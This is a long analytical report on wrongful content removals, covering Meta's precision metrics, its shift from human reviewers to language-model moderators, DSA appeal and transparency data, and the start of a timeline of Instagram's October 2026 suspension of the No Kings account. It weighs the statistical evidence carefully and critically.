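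Group B loses almost twice as many posts as group A, although the classifier makes slightly fewer mistakes against group B. Group B's members would notice the 367 removals and could easily find 97 that were indefensible. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare the false-positive rates, which are the same for both groups.

Unequal rule-breaking is therefore a plausible explanation for unequal suspensions, but the studies don't prove that it is the whole explanation. Sharing a low-quality link doesn't itself break the rules, so the *Nature* researchers measured only something that tends to go with rule-breaking. A conservative could also object that the rules themselves were biased, however evenly the software applied them. Macpherson notes that during the pandemic and the 2020 election, most platforms judged posts against sources such as the World Health Organization and local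 election offices. Someone who distrusted those sources would consider a rule against contradicting them biased. The ratings by Republicans answer part of this objection, because they show that the difference in news quality did not depend on liberal judges.

Reset.Tech Australia came closest to comparing false-positive rates directly, since it followed equal numbers of posts from both sides of a vote. On X, seven of the eight possible wrong removals were #VoteNo posts, but those seven came from only four accounts, and the eighth came from one #VoteYes account. This is weak evidence of bias against the No campaign, because a split of four accounts to one or wider would occur by chance more than a third of the time if X treated both sides alike. To reliably tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 rule-abiding posts from each side, all from different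 accounts, and would need to know who deleted any that disappeared.

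## Meta's count of its own mistakes and its move to AI reviewers

Meta knows which posts it removed and which their authors deleted, so it can measure wrong removals far better than an outsider can. It first published worldwide figures in December 2025, eleven months after Zuckerberg announced that the company would remove less.

### The January 2025 decision

In a video on 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. Meta dropped some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. It limited automatic detection to illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, it would act only after somebody reported a post. It also raised the thresholds at which its software removed posts, accepting that it would miss more violations.

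Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that engineers then audited the automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes while they worked on them, and gave other classifiers more signals. Some removals now needed several layers of review.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that the changes to harmful-content policies worried him more than the end of US fact-checking, which Meta had announced the same day. Meta would now wait for user reports before acting on bullying or posts about self-harm, so someone would have to see a post before Meta acted on it. Waiting for reports doesn't fully protect political speech, because people can report their opponents' posts. Meta removed the cartoon of Khamenei after another user reported it.

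Before the change, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that weekly mistakes there had fallen by more than 75%.

SMEX, a digital-rights group, calls the early drop a by-product of looking for fewer violations, and Social Media Today makes the same objection to the later figures. The objection is reasonable. Engadget reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to about half that in the next quarter. If 15% of US removals were wrong in December 2024 and 10% were wrong by the middle of 2025, removals would have had to fall by more than 60% for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%. On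 those assumptions, the software became somewhat more accurate, but most of the drop in mistakes came from removing less.

People whose campaign posts stay up benefit either way, but the objection matters to anyone who treats the 75% as evidence of better software or wants to know what Meta gave up to achieve it.

### How Meta counts wrong removals

To estimate precision, Meta has people relabel a sample of the content it acted on, in several languages. Because another sample would give a slightly different estimate, Meta reports a 95% confidence range, calculated so that about 95 out of 100 such samples would produce a range containing the true value.

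A larger sample gives a narrower range. If precision is around 91%, a simple random sample of about 3,100 removals is enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. An equally precise estimate for Portuguese alone would need another 3,100 removals in Portuguese, which is not many for a company that removes millions of items a day.

The range accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't cover mistakes by the labellers, which Meta acknowledges but says do not typically affect the result. If true precision were 91% and labellers misjudged 5% of items at random, they would report about 87%. If they instead repeated half of the original mistakes because they shared the same misunderstandings, as could easily happen with Arabic dialects, they would report 95.5%.

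Meta says the measurement covers "the majority" of its enforcement actions but doesn't say which ones it leaves out. The measurement also covers only content, so it doesn't show how many accounts Meta wrongly disabled.

The second metric, false-positive volume, is the estimated number of wrong removals. Meta calculates it separately for each type of harm, by multiplying the number of removals by the share that were wrong, and then adds up the results. An example with invented precision figures shows why it doesn't simply use the overall rate:

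| | Removals | Precision | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 million | 95% | 15 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 70% | 2.4 million |
| Both | 308 million | about 94% | 17.4 million |

Applying the overall 94% precision to violence and incitement would give about 450,000 wrong removals, less than a fifth of the real number. But when Meta has too few samples for a category, it uses the precision of the next larger grouping. This could hide an unusually high error rate in a small category.

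### One removal in ten and one post in a thousand

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, with precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports upwards of 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, a combined total of more than half a million a day.

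Meta described its wrong removals both as about one removal in ten and as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, and both descriptions are correct. The counts and percentages work out to roughly 490 million removals, of which about 53 million, or 11%, were wrong. Meta says only that people produced "hundreds of billions" of items. If the total was 200 billion, the wrong removals were 0.026% of it.

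The smaller figure is close to a false-positive rate, because nearly all posts comply with the rules. But it is an average over all posts, including holiday photographs and birthday greetings, which the software is unlikely to remove. A campaign volunteer who quotes a president's insult is much more likely than the average user to have a post wrongly removed, and neither figure measures how much more likely.

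The published series is short:

| Period | Facebook precision | Instagram precision |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | above 90% | above 87% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about the same, apart from a bug | about the same, apart from a bug |
| First half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

If precision on Instagram started at just above 87%, the share of removals there that were wrong fell by more than a third. The December 2024 estimate of 10% to 20% doesn't belong in the same series, because it left out large spam attacks and Meta does not mention that exclusion in its description of the new metric.

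In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta calls "a very brief period". Meta does not say how long the period was or what kinds of posts were affected. Quarterly averages barely reflect such episodes, even when they fall in the last week before an election. At the third quarter's volumes, a week of doubled false positives would have added about 4 million wrong removals but lowered the quarter's precision by less than one percentage point.

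### The figures Meta does not publish

*Cross-Policy Data* reports precision and false-positive volume for all of Meta's policies combined. The company gives no figure for political speech, individual languages or the weeks around an election.

The totals mostly reflect content other than political speech. At 36.5 million wrong removals and just over 90% precision, Facebook must have removed at least 365 million items in the quarter. Meta usually reports hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam and less than 10 million for violence and incitement. Precision under the rules that most often catch political speech could therefore be very low without reducing the average much, because those rules account for so few of the removals.

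Meta could probably produce a figure for political posts removed by mistake. In 2024, Instagram already had software that identified political posts so it could avoid recommending them. Meta could run the same software on a sample of removals and have people check the results.

The Oversight Board asked for something similar years ago. In a case about Punjabi criticism of the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation in India, it urged Meta to publish error rates for each rule by country and language. In late 2023 Meta was still defining its accuracy metrics. The Board also asked for error rates in its opinion on cross-check, the programme that gives listed accounts extra human review before Meta acts against them. It wanted Meta to weight wrong removals by the views the posts would probably have received, and missed violations by the views they did receive. This would distinguish a campaign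 video with a large expected audience from a comment that three people saw. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta reported that it could now produce such metrics for its mistake-prevention programmes, but was still validating them and had not decided how to publish them.

Independent accountants have examined Meta's enforcement metrics before. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) includes Ernst & Young's report on the metrics for the last quarter of 2021. Meta did not yet publish precision, so the accountants did not examine it. Accountants could now check the sampling and arithmetic behind that figure, but judging whether a Palestinian or Brazilian post broke a rule would take people who know the language and the politics.

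### Why a new rule changes the error rate

Meta measures precision against its own rules, and in January 2025 it changed some of them. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in a month. Of these, 600 are threats, and 590 of those break its rules. The other 400 are harsh statements about immigrants, which are harder to judge, and only 280 break its rules. The platform then decides to allow all such statements.

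| | Removals | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |
| New rule, software not yet updated | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| New rule, software updated | 600 | 590 | 98% |

The software has become no better at recognising threats, but its precision rises from 87% to 98% because it no longer judges the harder cases. In the interim, its measured precision is much lower, because removals that counted as correct the month before now count as mistakes.

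A broader rule can remove more speech and still improve Meta's error figure, as the old ban on "shaheed" probably did. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when it appeared together with signals of a threat. Meta will count any removal that follows this rule as correct, even if outsiders object to the rule.

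Such changes have altered Meta's past statistics. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), the company stopped classifying "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech in 2020, and then revised its figures for removals, appeals and restored posts over the previous three quarters. Later that year it clarified its nudity rule and restored previously removed posts, which changed the figure for restored content.

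Meta could measure how much of the improvement came from better software and how much from easier rules by keeping a fixed sample of old posts and having reviewers label it under both the old rules and the new ones. It could then run the old and new systems on that sample and compare the results.

### What happened to violating content

Meta's measure of missed violations is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to violating content. It stayed about the same for most rules after January 2025. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook:

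| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | higher again | the changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
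| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | events in the world |

The share roughly tripled, but not all of that is a real increase, because the new labelling procedures make the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones. The second-quarter explanation is the most informative, because Meta attributed an increase in violent content to the new policy even though it had every reason to present the policy as harmless. Meta said it had since taken measures to limit the increase.

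Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Social Media Today points out that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters and concludes that users were seeing more of it. That may be right, but the fall in detection isn't enough to show it. If Meta waits for reports, the share of bullying it finds before users report it will fall even if it removes the same posts.

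The prevalence of nudity on Facebook, by contrast, fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. This is some evidence that better software can reduce missed violations while precision holds steady, at least for nude images. It is much weaker evidence about political speech, where the meaning depends on who is speaking and why.

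### From human reviewers to language models

By early 2025 Meta was testing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help judge whether posts broke its rules. It also used them to remove posts from review queues when it was highly confident they broke no rule. This second use posed little danger to legitimate speech, because a mistake would leave up a post that broke the rules.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced systems would take over much of outside reviewers' work "over the next few years". These reviewers come from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In Meta's early tests, the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had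 caught. Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed current methods.

By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took the goal to mean that AI would soon make virtually all content decisions, but the 90% applies only to certain categories. The 50% is a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to people, and software was already making most removals without human review.

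heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta had used Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason.

### How a model applies a written rule

An ordinary classifier learns only from labelled posts, but a language model can also use the text of the rule. In a typical set-up, the software gives the model the policy with its definitions and exceptions, the post, and sometimes context such as the comment it replies to. The model judges whether the post meets the definition and whether an exception applies, then returns a verdict, often with a reason. The platform's enforcement system acts on the verdict or passes the case to a person.

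A language model given the volunteer's "vermin" caption can recognise that the writer is reporting somebody else's insult and find the exception for condemnation. It can also connect "On Sunday we clear him out" with the vote if the software has supplied the date. The platform can change a rule by editing its text, without first collecting thousands of new labelled examples.

The model's decisions still depend on the rules it follows and how it was trained. A model that followed Meta's old guidance on "death to" perfectly would have removed "marg bar Khamenei" just as the human moderator did. According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions are useful because they include many hard cases, but a model can also learn the reviewers' misunderstandings from them, as Facebook's Arabic classifier did.

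### The same misreading in thousands of posts

Different human reviewers make mistakes on different posts. Suppose 20 campaign slogans each appear in 10,000 harmless posts, and reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the posts at random. Each slogan loses about 500 posts, and most appeals succeed because a second reviewer will probably read the post correctly.

A model with the same 5% error rate could always read 19 of the slogans correctly and always misread the twentieth. It would make the same total of 10,000 mistakes and have the same overall precision, but all of the mistakes would affect one campaign. If the same model also handled the appeals, it would probably misread the slogan again and reject them.

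Real systems fall in between. Human reviewers who work from the same guidance make some of the same mistakes. A language model may change its answer when a user rewords a post, so its errors are less uniform than those of a matching bank. A repeated error is also easier to fix, because engineers who notice it can correct the instructions once and restore all the affected posts together. Whether that helps a campaign depends on how quickly they notice the error.

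Switching from Gemini to Muse Spark may change which slogans are misread, even if the average error rate stays the same, so a test of Gemini doesn't show where Muse Spark will fail.

### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess". Employees described "skeleton teams", some about half their former size, and said it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a difficult case. An insider had earlier told the Financial Times that the models still removed or shadow-banned harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

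Meta replied that in its latest tests, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than humans and found 10% more violations. These are relative changes. If human reviewers were wrong in 10 out of every 100 removals, the systems would be wrong in 8.7. If humans found 70 out of every 100 violations, the systems would find 77. This is a real improvement, because a platform cannot reduce both kinds of error at once just by moving a threshold, but it is modest and far smaller than the 60% reduction Meta reported for sexual solicitation.

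The employees could be right even if Meta's average is accurate. Suppose nine-tenths of human reviewers' mistakes concern nudity, scams and similar content, and the model makes 20% fewer of those mistakes but 50% more on everything else, including satire and political slogans. The overall reduction would still be 13%. Meta has not said how its average breaks down by language or subject, which model it tested, or who decided the correct answer when the model and the human disagreed.

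The employees' evidence also has problems. They are anonymous, their colleagues are losing their jobs to these systems, and they probably hear more about failures than about the millions of decisions that nobody disputes. They gave no error rate. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, of 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate, but a group that becomes better known will also receive more reports, and the count doesn't separate decisions by language models from other takedowns. The restrictions on political accounts in Brazil and the US that autumn aren't conclusive either. Meta's explanation for the No Kings suspension, for example, involved bot detection, not a model misreading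 a post.

Four co-chairs of the Oversight Board take a position between the two. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer wrong removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. The Oversight Board (2024) had already called for rigorous and continual evaluation of automated systems.

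A fair comparison of human and AI reviewers would start with a random sample of political posts that Meta has sent for review, in several languages and from the weeks before a vote. A human reviewer and the model would judge each post separately. Native speakers who know the local politics would then decide the correct answer without knowing which verdict came from the model. The sample would have to include posts that the human or the model left up, so that the test measured missed violations as well as wrong removals. The posts would also have to be recent, because the model may have been trained on reviewers' decisions about last year's slogans.

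If human reviewers were wrong in 10% of their removals and the model in 15%, checking only about 700 removals from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Confirming an improvement from 10% to 8.7% would require nearly 8,000 from each. The researchers would also need to group the errors by slogan or image to find out whether they were scattered or all affected one campaign.

Such a test would not check the employees' complaint that mistakes have become harder to correct. Checking that would require Meta to publish how long wrongly removed posts stayed down before and after the change. If a model made 13% fewer wrong removals but each took twice as long to reverse, legitimate posts would spend about 74% more time offline in total.

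## What appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act show

Meta decides which worldwide error figures to publish, but in the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report on their moderation decisions and on users' complaints about them. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the heaviest duties fall on very large platforms, those that 10% of the EU population visit each month.

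### From a statement of reasons to a court

If the volunteer with the "vermin" caption lives in the EU, the platform that removed the post must send them a statement of reasons. According to *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the statement must include the type of restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual ground behind it, any use of software to detect the post or decide on it, and the ways to contest the decision.

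The volunteer can then complain to the platform, which reviews its own decision. If that fails, an outside dispute body can examine the case. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that the EU had eleven such bodies by September 2026, all free for users, and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. The volunteer can also go to court, as Mekić did over his hidden X account. Someone who reports a post can use the same procedures if the platform leaves it up.

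The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Very few disputes went to outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

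*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tallies the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million complaints and reversed 39.1% of the disputed decisions, at least in part. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% against the platform.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

According to the same tally, the reversal rate is the closest thing the DSA offers to a platform's own measure of its error rate. But the reversal rate can be very different from the error rate across all removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 0.5% of the removals, and 30% of those 5,000 appeals succeed. The 1,500 confirmed reversals are 0.15% of all removals. Applying the 30% to every removal would give 300,000 mistakes, 200 times the number confirmed.

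The appeals don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has rechecked the other 995,000 removals. Each row below is compatible with the same 30% reversal rate, assuming the platform decided every appeal correctly.

| Share of unappealed removals that were wrong | All wrong removals | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 5% | 51,250 | 5.1% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 30% |

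In the middle row, appeals correct only about 3% of the mistakes. To find out which row is right, someone would have to recheck a random sample of removals, like the one used for Meta's precision figures.

The reversal rate also depends on how readily a platform admits mistakes. A platform that rejected every appeal would have a reversal rate of zero. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users contested, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may have made fewer mistakes, or it may have rejected more good appeals.

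The totals also include decisions that aren't about speech. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%, and most of these decisions were probably about product listings. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose any of their outcomes.

### Who appeals, and why they win

People appeal when they notice a removal, think it was wrong and care enough to object. A shop owner locked out of an account has a strong reason to appeal. Someone who lost a comment that only three people had seen has very little reason to, and a campaign volunteer may lose interest once the vote is over.

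Long waits discourage appeals to outside bodies in particular. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, takes an average of 65 days per decision, according to its *Transparency Report*. At that pace, a volunteer whose post was removed nine days before an election and who filed a dispute the same day would get an answer eight weeks after the vote. The Centre's forms are available in only seven languages, and many users have never heard of it. In October 2025 the Centre described dispute bodies as Europe's best-kept secret, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*.

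Good cases are probably overrepresented among appeals, as with Facebook's Arabic takedowns, but because appealing is free, spammers also do it, which lowers the share of good cases. In the second half of 2025, platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them.

Sullivan and colleagues, who write from experience with a working group of platforms, think outside appeals should cost something. They cite a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which players acted out moderation disputes. Players acting as platforms became more accurate when complainants could appeal to an outsider, but the outsider's decision was binding and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The final law made decisions non-binding and let dispute bodies charge a small fee. Because users choose the body, competition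 pushed the fee to zero. Hungary's body, the last to charge, dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. A fee would probably raise the reversal rate by discouraging weak cases, without changing what platforms remove. It would also discourage some people with good cases and little money.

Some reversals don't correct an error. Meta restored the post with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" but maintained that it broke the rules. A seller may win by sending a missing document that the platform rightly asked for. A platform may also give in because defending the decision costs more than the post is worth to it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work, ended with the platform changing its decision early. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at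 another. Many of these reversals were surely corrections, but a difference that large suggests that platforms' settlement policies matter too.

Failed appeals can be mistakes as well, as the one over the Colombian police cartoon was.

### A year at Appeals Centre Europe

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. By the end of the period it had made 10,285 decisions. It could examine the content in only 2,907 of those cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907.

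| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Decision to leave a post up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Of these, posts reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting those decisions as wins raises users' success rate from 59% to 88%. The 85.5% success rate for all dispute bodies in late 2025 probably includes many such default wins. At User Rights, 66% of decisions about restricted content were based on missing information.

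The 52% overturn rate for removed posts is weak evidence about political speech. The Centre overturned 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations, 12 of 20 under rules on violence and crime, and 35 of 77 under rules on hate speech. Even if the 20 violence and crime cases were a random sample, the 60% overturn rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%.

The 70% for hate speech comes from many more cases, but campaign groups submitted a large share of them after looking for posts that broke the rules, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech platforms miss. Three of these groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. The Slovak group, digiQ, had the highest success rate, at 84%, with posts mostly in Slovak that filters had missed or platforms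 had not assessed. Like the cases Human Rights Watch collected about Palestine, the groups' disputes show that mistakes happened and perhaps where to look for more.

HateAid (2025), a campaign group that supports victims of online abuse, similarly found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even after complaints and, in many cases, external dispute proceedings.

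The Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but reviewed fewer than 150, or under 3%. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke a rule, but they sometimes replied that they couldn't find it or sent only the text of the user's profile. In some cases there may have been no such post, because the platform had suspended the account for behaving like a bot. The 35% overturn rate can't be extended to the unexamined cases, since the platforms may have sent the files that were easiest to find or defend.

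YouTube said in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. The two have since signed an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content to the Centre.

A user who wins by default may still not get the account back. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers conducted, lists five problem areas, including how case information is exchanged and how decisions are carried out.

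In November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to fulfil them. Users who appeal a removal or demotion will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). That would help the volunteer, who could point out that the president said "vermin" first. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, lists unjustified account suspensions among the problems the promises leave unsolved.

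### What platforms report about automation and accuracy

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without users' personal data, to the Transparency Database, a public archive that the Commission opened in September 2023. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from its first four months. Software enforced most of the decisions, and platforms applied 99% of them throughout the EU and its neighbours in the European Economic Area. The law did not require platforms to state the language of the post.

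Since early 2026, the platforms' periodic reports have had to follow a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that the reports and the database now use the same categories, so anyone can check one against the other.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made that check for eight platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The two sources often contradicted each other. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual, although it supposedly acted on the same day users posted the content. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database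 contained only 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database contained none. The database would therefore have no record of X removing a political post under its own rules.

The reports also contain each platform's own figures for how well its software performs:

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
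| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | 84.0% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% |

TikTok reported about the same precision as Facebook and far higher recall, but the two platforms can't have measured the same thing. Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, so its accuracy could round to 100% only if no more than about 1% of the items tested broke a rule. TikTok's three figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of its items did. Software that flagged every one of those items would have a precision of 96%, so TikTok's 97.6% is little evidence of how its software treats ordinary posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, higher than it reported, whatever share of the posts broke a rule. Snapchat may have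 averaged several systems. YouTube's recall, read literally, means that its software caught about one violation in 670, but the figure more likely reflects an unusual definition of recall.

The template asks for these figures in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24, a breakdown that Meta does not publish worldwide. X covered seven languages, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. Arabic is not an official EU language, so even a complete report would not cover it.

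### An election in more than a billion records

Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections while protecting freedom of expression, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. If they moderate differently before a vote, the database ought to reveal it. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for such a change around the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024. They downloaded 1.58 billion statements from eight platforms for March to October. (The totals they give for each platform add up to only about 1.33 billion.)

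The researchers counted each day's statements and measured how long after publication the platforms acted. They compared trends before the vote, in the weeks after it and in the following months, and used software to find dates when the pattern shifted. They then examined the eight most prominent spikes to see whether the types of content or the stated reasons differed from those on ordinary days.

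Activity on most platforms grew slightly faster in the weeks after the vote, but Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change they could link to it. They suggest that some shifts followed other events, such as new sanctions on Belarus and a worldwide computer failure in July. This explanation is little more than a guess, because some news event can be found to match almost any date.

Only one of the eight spikes clearly concerned elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against a large number of comments for election misinformation. Users had posted them in July, after Europeans had voted, so they may have concerned another election. The spike was easy to identify because LinkedIn had used a specific label for harm to elections. Labels elsewhere were too vague for this. On average, platforms gave "scope of platform service" as the category in 41% of statements, compared with 43% when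 the database opened. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any optional fields.

The platforms told the Commission that they had taken special measures for the election. Tessa and colleagues offer several explanations for the flat record, including that the measures were small, that they didn't produce statements of reasons, or that they were hard to see in the database. The last is plausible because the platforms filed more than 5 million statements a day, so an extra 10,000 wrong removals of campaign posts every day would have raised the total by less than 0.2%.

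### Looking for political speech

Researchers can't use any of these records to isolate political speech. The database category for harm to "civic discourse or elections" describes the rule a post supposedly broke, not what the post was about. Election misinformation would belong there, while the police cartoon would have appeared under dangerous organisations and a volunteer's repeated polling-station link under spam. The statements contain only metadata, so Trujillo and colleagues could not look up the posts, and researchers can't sort them by topic.

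The harmonised reports use the same categories and have the same gap. Appeals Centre Europe sees the posts themselves and mentions legitimate political speech among hundreds of unfair removals, but it has no category for such speech and gives no count. Its reviewers could easily record this by ticking a box for each case, though the count would still cover only removals that people appealed.

### Two readings of 50 million reversals

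The Commission presents the reversals as evidence that the DSA protects users. heise online's *50 million times right* agrees, arguing that much of what the systems flagged proved legitimate on closer inspection. The people who won their appeals did benefit, but some would have won without the law, because Meta and several other platforms already offered appeals.

Critics, including many in the United States, say the DSA causes over-removal. A platform that fails in its duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, whereas a single wrong removal costs it almost nothing, so deleting doubtful posts looks safer. The Future of Free Speech suspected that Germany's NetzDG had a similar effect. The DSA also puts some pressure on platforms against over-removal, since Meta's promises in November, which averted a possible fine, covered appeals as well as reports. Meta also promised to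 put the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. This will probably lead to more reports and so to more removals, both right and wrong.

The Commission points out that platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. This evidence against the critics is weakened by how platforms classify their decisions. When a post breaks both the law and their rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest classify it as a breach of their rules. Snapchat marked 28.9% of its decisions under its own terms as also involving illegal content. A platform can also tighten its terms to avoid breaking the law, and every resulting removal would count towards the 99%.

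Platforms left up hate speech even after it was reported, so they don't simply delete whatever might get them into trouble. But they can miss clear violations and remove harmless posts at the same time, as Meta did with the word "shaheed".

The 50 million reversals fit both readings, because successful appeals would also have risen if the law had caused millions of additional wrong removals. A better test would compare periods before and after the law took effect, inside and outside the EU, by the share of removals that were wrong. Meta's precision figures don't allow that comparison, because they are worldwide and begin two years after the DSA started to apply to the largest platforms.

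## The No Kings suspension in the 2026 US midterm campaign

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA. When Instagram suspended a protest group's account 17 days before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the public learned most of what it knew from Meta's spokesman and the locked-out organisers.

The account belonged to the No Kings Coalition, which organises demonstrations against President Trump. The coalition describes its events as nonpartisan efforts to raise turnout, according to IANS's *US Senators press Meta* (2026). On Saturday 17 October, organisers held thousands of events to get people to vote before election day as part of the coalition's fourth national day of action, "No Kings: Vote Early".

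### Four hours on 17 October

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1:30 p.m. | The account disappears and its administrators lose access |
| About 2:30 p.m. | By Meta's account, an automated review finds that the suspension was wrong |
| 3:03 p.m. | The page is visible again, and Meta admits the mistake in an email to the coalition |
| 5:41 p.m. | Administrators regain access |
| Just after 6 p.m. | Meta publishes its first explanation |

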